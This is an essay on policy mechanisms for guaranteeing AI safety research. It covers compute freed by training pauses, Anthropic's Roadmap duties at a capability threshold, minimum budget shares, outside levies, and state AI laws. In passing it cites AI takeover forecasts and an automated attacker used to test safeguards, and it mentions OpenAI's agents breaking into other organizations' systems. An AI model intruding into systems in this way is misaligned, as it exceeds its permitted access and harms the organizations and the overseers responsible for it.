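A company could promise safety researchers the use of any chips freed when it halts a training run. OpenAI had no such rule during its 2026 pauses. A two-week halt to a run on 100,000 GPUs, roughly the size of Astra's, would free 33.6 million GPU-hours (100,000 × 24 × 14). A team that normally has 1,000 GPUs would need almost four years to use that many.

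Few teams have experiments ready to fill 100,000 GPUs at a day's notice, so it would be better for the company to spread the hours it owes them over the following year. That would give the team about 3,800 extra GPUs all year. At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, the hours would be worth about $100 million.

Dean and Larsen have proposed something similar, though they want a lasting slowdown instead of a pause. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, while research that doesn't advance capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. Only about a sixth of the freed compute goes to this other research. Both shares grow by roughly the same factor, so a company that did little safety research before the slowdown would still do fairly little during it, unless a rule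 reserved the freed compute for safety.

Dean and Larsen see the slowdown mainly as a way to gain time. They estimate that starting in January 2027 with a 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

Safety researchers may not need to wait for a pause to get more compute. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers early kept the probability of catastrophe within one percentage point of its level under the best tested rule that also cut capability research.

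The company would decide what counted as a pause, so it could call a halt "maintenance" and owe nothing. More seriously, the rule would make executives less willing to stop. If a two-week halt created a $100 million debt on top of the delay, they might let a worrying run continue. Reserving only a tenth of the freed hours would weaken this deterrent and still give the team 38% more compute for a year.

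### Research duties at a capability threshold

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most of them with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress openly. It hopes publishing them will push the company to do work that is otherwise hard to prioritize and resource because it requires sacrifices from several departments and can conflict with commercial priorities. Long-horizon safety research is hard to prioritize and resource for the same reasons.

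The policy links some of these goals to the threshold for automated AI research. At that point, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them for threats, in addition to pursuing the moonshot security projects and using interpretability to assess its models. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

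Anthropic plans to publish its progress and have at least one disinterested outside expert review it. But according to a footnote, this part of the policy only summarizes plans from other parts and related documents, so much of its content depends on the Roadmap, which Anthropic can change.

Anthropic records those changes in an update log, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the old wording. Four of the goals match the plans for the threshold:

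| Goal | First target date | Position after October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch moonshot security projects | April 1, 2026 | Launched two; later judged both broadly achieved and removed the goal |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Achieved early and removed |
| Assess alignment and check training against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
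| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyse them | January 1, 2027 | Still open |

Some of this work was real research. To test its biological weapons filters, Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with people competing for rewards. The attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took a day or two, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had set this goal in February with only moderate confidence, calling it a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. This suggests that a goal with a deadline can support research that takes eight months.

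One of the longer-term moonshots was a prototype of an extremely secure research environment, with networks isolated from the outside world. About five weeks after announcing that work had begun, Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from May to September so that it could put the resources into more ordinary security improvements. Anthropic may have been right to judge that these would do more for safety, but its managers still took resources from a long-term project to meet a nearer need, which is what a research guarantee is supposed to prevent.

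The alignment goal centred on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. The company did much of what it had planned, and all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. However, it tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned. On October 19 it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. The only alignment promise left on the Roadmap was to keep the public constitution up to date.

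Twenty-two days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The Roadmap had described this as plausible "as soon as early 2027", by which time the company expected to have achieved most of its goals. When Anthropic reached the threshold early, the moonshot goal was already off the list and the alignment goal had no replacement. Reaching the threshold did not appear to require Anthropic to start any new research.

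Two days after the announcement, Zinner reported that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and had promised further reports. The day before the announcement, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. That judgment is consistent with the announcement, which was about expected future models, but the difference between current and future models could affect outside review. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If no current model has crossed it, Anthropic could argue that this requirement doesn't apply yet, even though its plans for the threshold also include a review.

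A company can easily weaken research duties like these by choosing goals it would have pursued anyway, dropping the difficult ones, or disputing that it has reached the threshold. If Anthropic's July models had already crossed that threshold, as METR thought plausible, the duties began almost four months late.

A stronger version would state an amount, such as 10% of research compute for alignment for two years, starting within 90 days of the threshold. ptd's proposal to tie safety compute to Epoch AI's capability index would also leave less room for argument, because the company would not control the index. Both versions cost nothing until the company reaches the threshold and a lot right after, when its executives may be least willing to pay. Both would also start too late for a problem that takes four years to solve. Smaller amounts at earlier thresholds would give researchers more time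 and spread out the cost.

### A minimum share with an outside check

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This is the best-known proposal for a minimum share.

The proposed third is far above the 6% of research compute that Anthropic used for safety work in one week of July 2026. AI-led research and development used about 12% that week, according to EconoTimes. The 6% and the proposed third are not directly comparable, because a budget also includes salaries, but they give a rough idea of the size of the change.

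If a company raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to a third without moving any staff, its other research would lose 29% of its compute. Under the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, that other research would progress about 14% more slowly (0.71^0.45 ≈ 0.86). Safety research would progress a little more than twice as fast (5.6^0.45 ≈ 2.2) if it follows the same formula. A 14% slowdown would matter to a company in a close race, but in percentage terms, safety research would speed up much more than other research slowed down.

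Williams and Freund suggested a minimum level of staffing or investment for Anthropic's Roadmap goals, which would be a much smaller commitment. For example, Anthropic could have promised to keep 15 people on the moonshots until the end of 2026. That promise would have let Anthropic change the moonshots' deadlines in May, but not move the staff. But a minimum attached to one goal disappears if the company drops that goal, so a minimum for alignment work as a whole would offer better protection.

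Outsiders need to be able to check the amount, whatever it is. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute figures but has not promised a minimum. OpenAI promised an amount in its Superalignment pledge but did not provide for an outside check.

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's proposal, wants minimum compute shares for customers and for "transparent safety research". The customers' minimum would stop a company from meeting its safety target entirely by cutting customers' compute. Transparency would let outside scientists judge whether the work was really safety research, though companies would need exceptions for results that could help attackers.

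### Money held outside the company

A company can't take back money it has given to an independent foundation when it gets busy with other work. A government could collect the money through a fee on each major release or a levy on compute. A 1% levy on Anthropic's current compute spending would raise nearly $400 million a year, more than 50 times what OpenAI gave the UK's Alignment Project. Cancer research offers some support for this approach, since public funders paid for nearly all of the longest trials with a known sponsor.

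OpenAI's nonprofit parent is another possible source of funding. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI risks. Alignment research could qualify, but so could many other projects. Much of the nonprofit's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it gains when the company's products sell and would be less independent than a funder with no shares in an AI company.

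The main weakness of outside funding is that it doesn't guarantee access to models. A university team with $20 million still can't study the internals of an unreleased model unless the company agrees. A levy might therefore have to come with a right to use recent models, including for experiments that retrain them or read their internal activity. There is some precedent for this kind of access. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to employees'. They assess risk, but a company could host visiting researchers in much the same way.

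Companies could undermine an outside fund by shrinking their own safety teams or by giving it access only to old models. The fund would take time to choose projects, and its researchers would often know less than the companies' own researchers about how the latest models work. If the money came from release fees, AI companies would probably press for research that made the next approval quicker, as drug companies have with the FDA's fees.

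### What current rules require

Recent laws and agreements deal mostly with disclosure, testing and control over releases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and, according to Williams and Freund, to report regularly on catastrophic risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law.

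| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main demands on models and releases | Research minimum among its main provisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
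| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 | No, though a safety team needs staff |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations; power to block dangerous models | No |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before an advanced model's release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | No |

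The White House accord comes closest to requiring research capacity because a company has to employ someone on its safety team. But the whole team could work on pre-release tests and misuse filters, so Alder, the imagined company with a strong veto and no long-term research, could comply without changing anything. SB 53 supports research by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster could help university researchers, but only if the state pays to build it, and it wouldn't give them access to companies' unreleased models.

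Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. CEO Dario Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The last two would give safety researchers more time before more capable models arrived, but none of the five sets a minimum for safety research.

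Lawmakers could first require companies to disclose the compute and staff they devote to safety research, without setting a minimum. A state that already requires regular safety reports could add these figures to them, with work on current and next models listed separately from the rest. Illinois's auditors could check the figures. Disclosure would add little cost for companies, and after a few years lawmakers could judge much better whether a minimum made sense.

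### The case against fixed quotas

A quota gives managers a reason to relabel work and to keep spending on work that isn't useful. In a small example, under an alignment goal it has since retired, Anthropic checked whether a sample of its training data fit Claude's constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later rerun also found nothing. Under a quota, a manager who was below the safety compute target in December might have kept running the check to reach it.

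Letting teams carry unused compute into the next year would reduce the pressure to waste it. But a minimum can also become a maximum, because once a company has met its 10%, a manager can refuse a promising experiment by pointing out that safety research already has its full share.

The strongest objection to quotas is that they make it harder to respond to an emergency. When OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organizations' systems, the company needed to move people into security quickly. Anthropic's decision to delay a moonshot in favour of basic security may also have been sensible. A strict minimum for long-horizon research could have prevented such a move even if the researchers supported it.

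A company could allow emergency loans of compute instead. Suppose its long-horizon team is entitled to 10% of research compute each quarter. With approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch, managers could borrow half of that for one quarter, and the team would get 12.5% in each of the next two quarters. If research compute stayed constant, the team would receive its full entitlement over the nine months. Managers could abuse the rule by declaring an emergency every quarter, so the company would have to limit loans to perhaps one a year. Repaying the compute also wouldn't bring back a researcher who left while the team was short of it.
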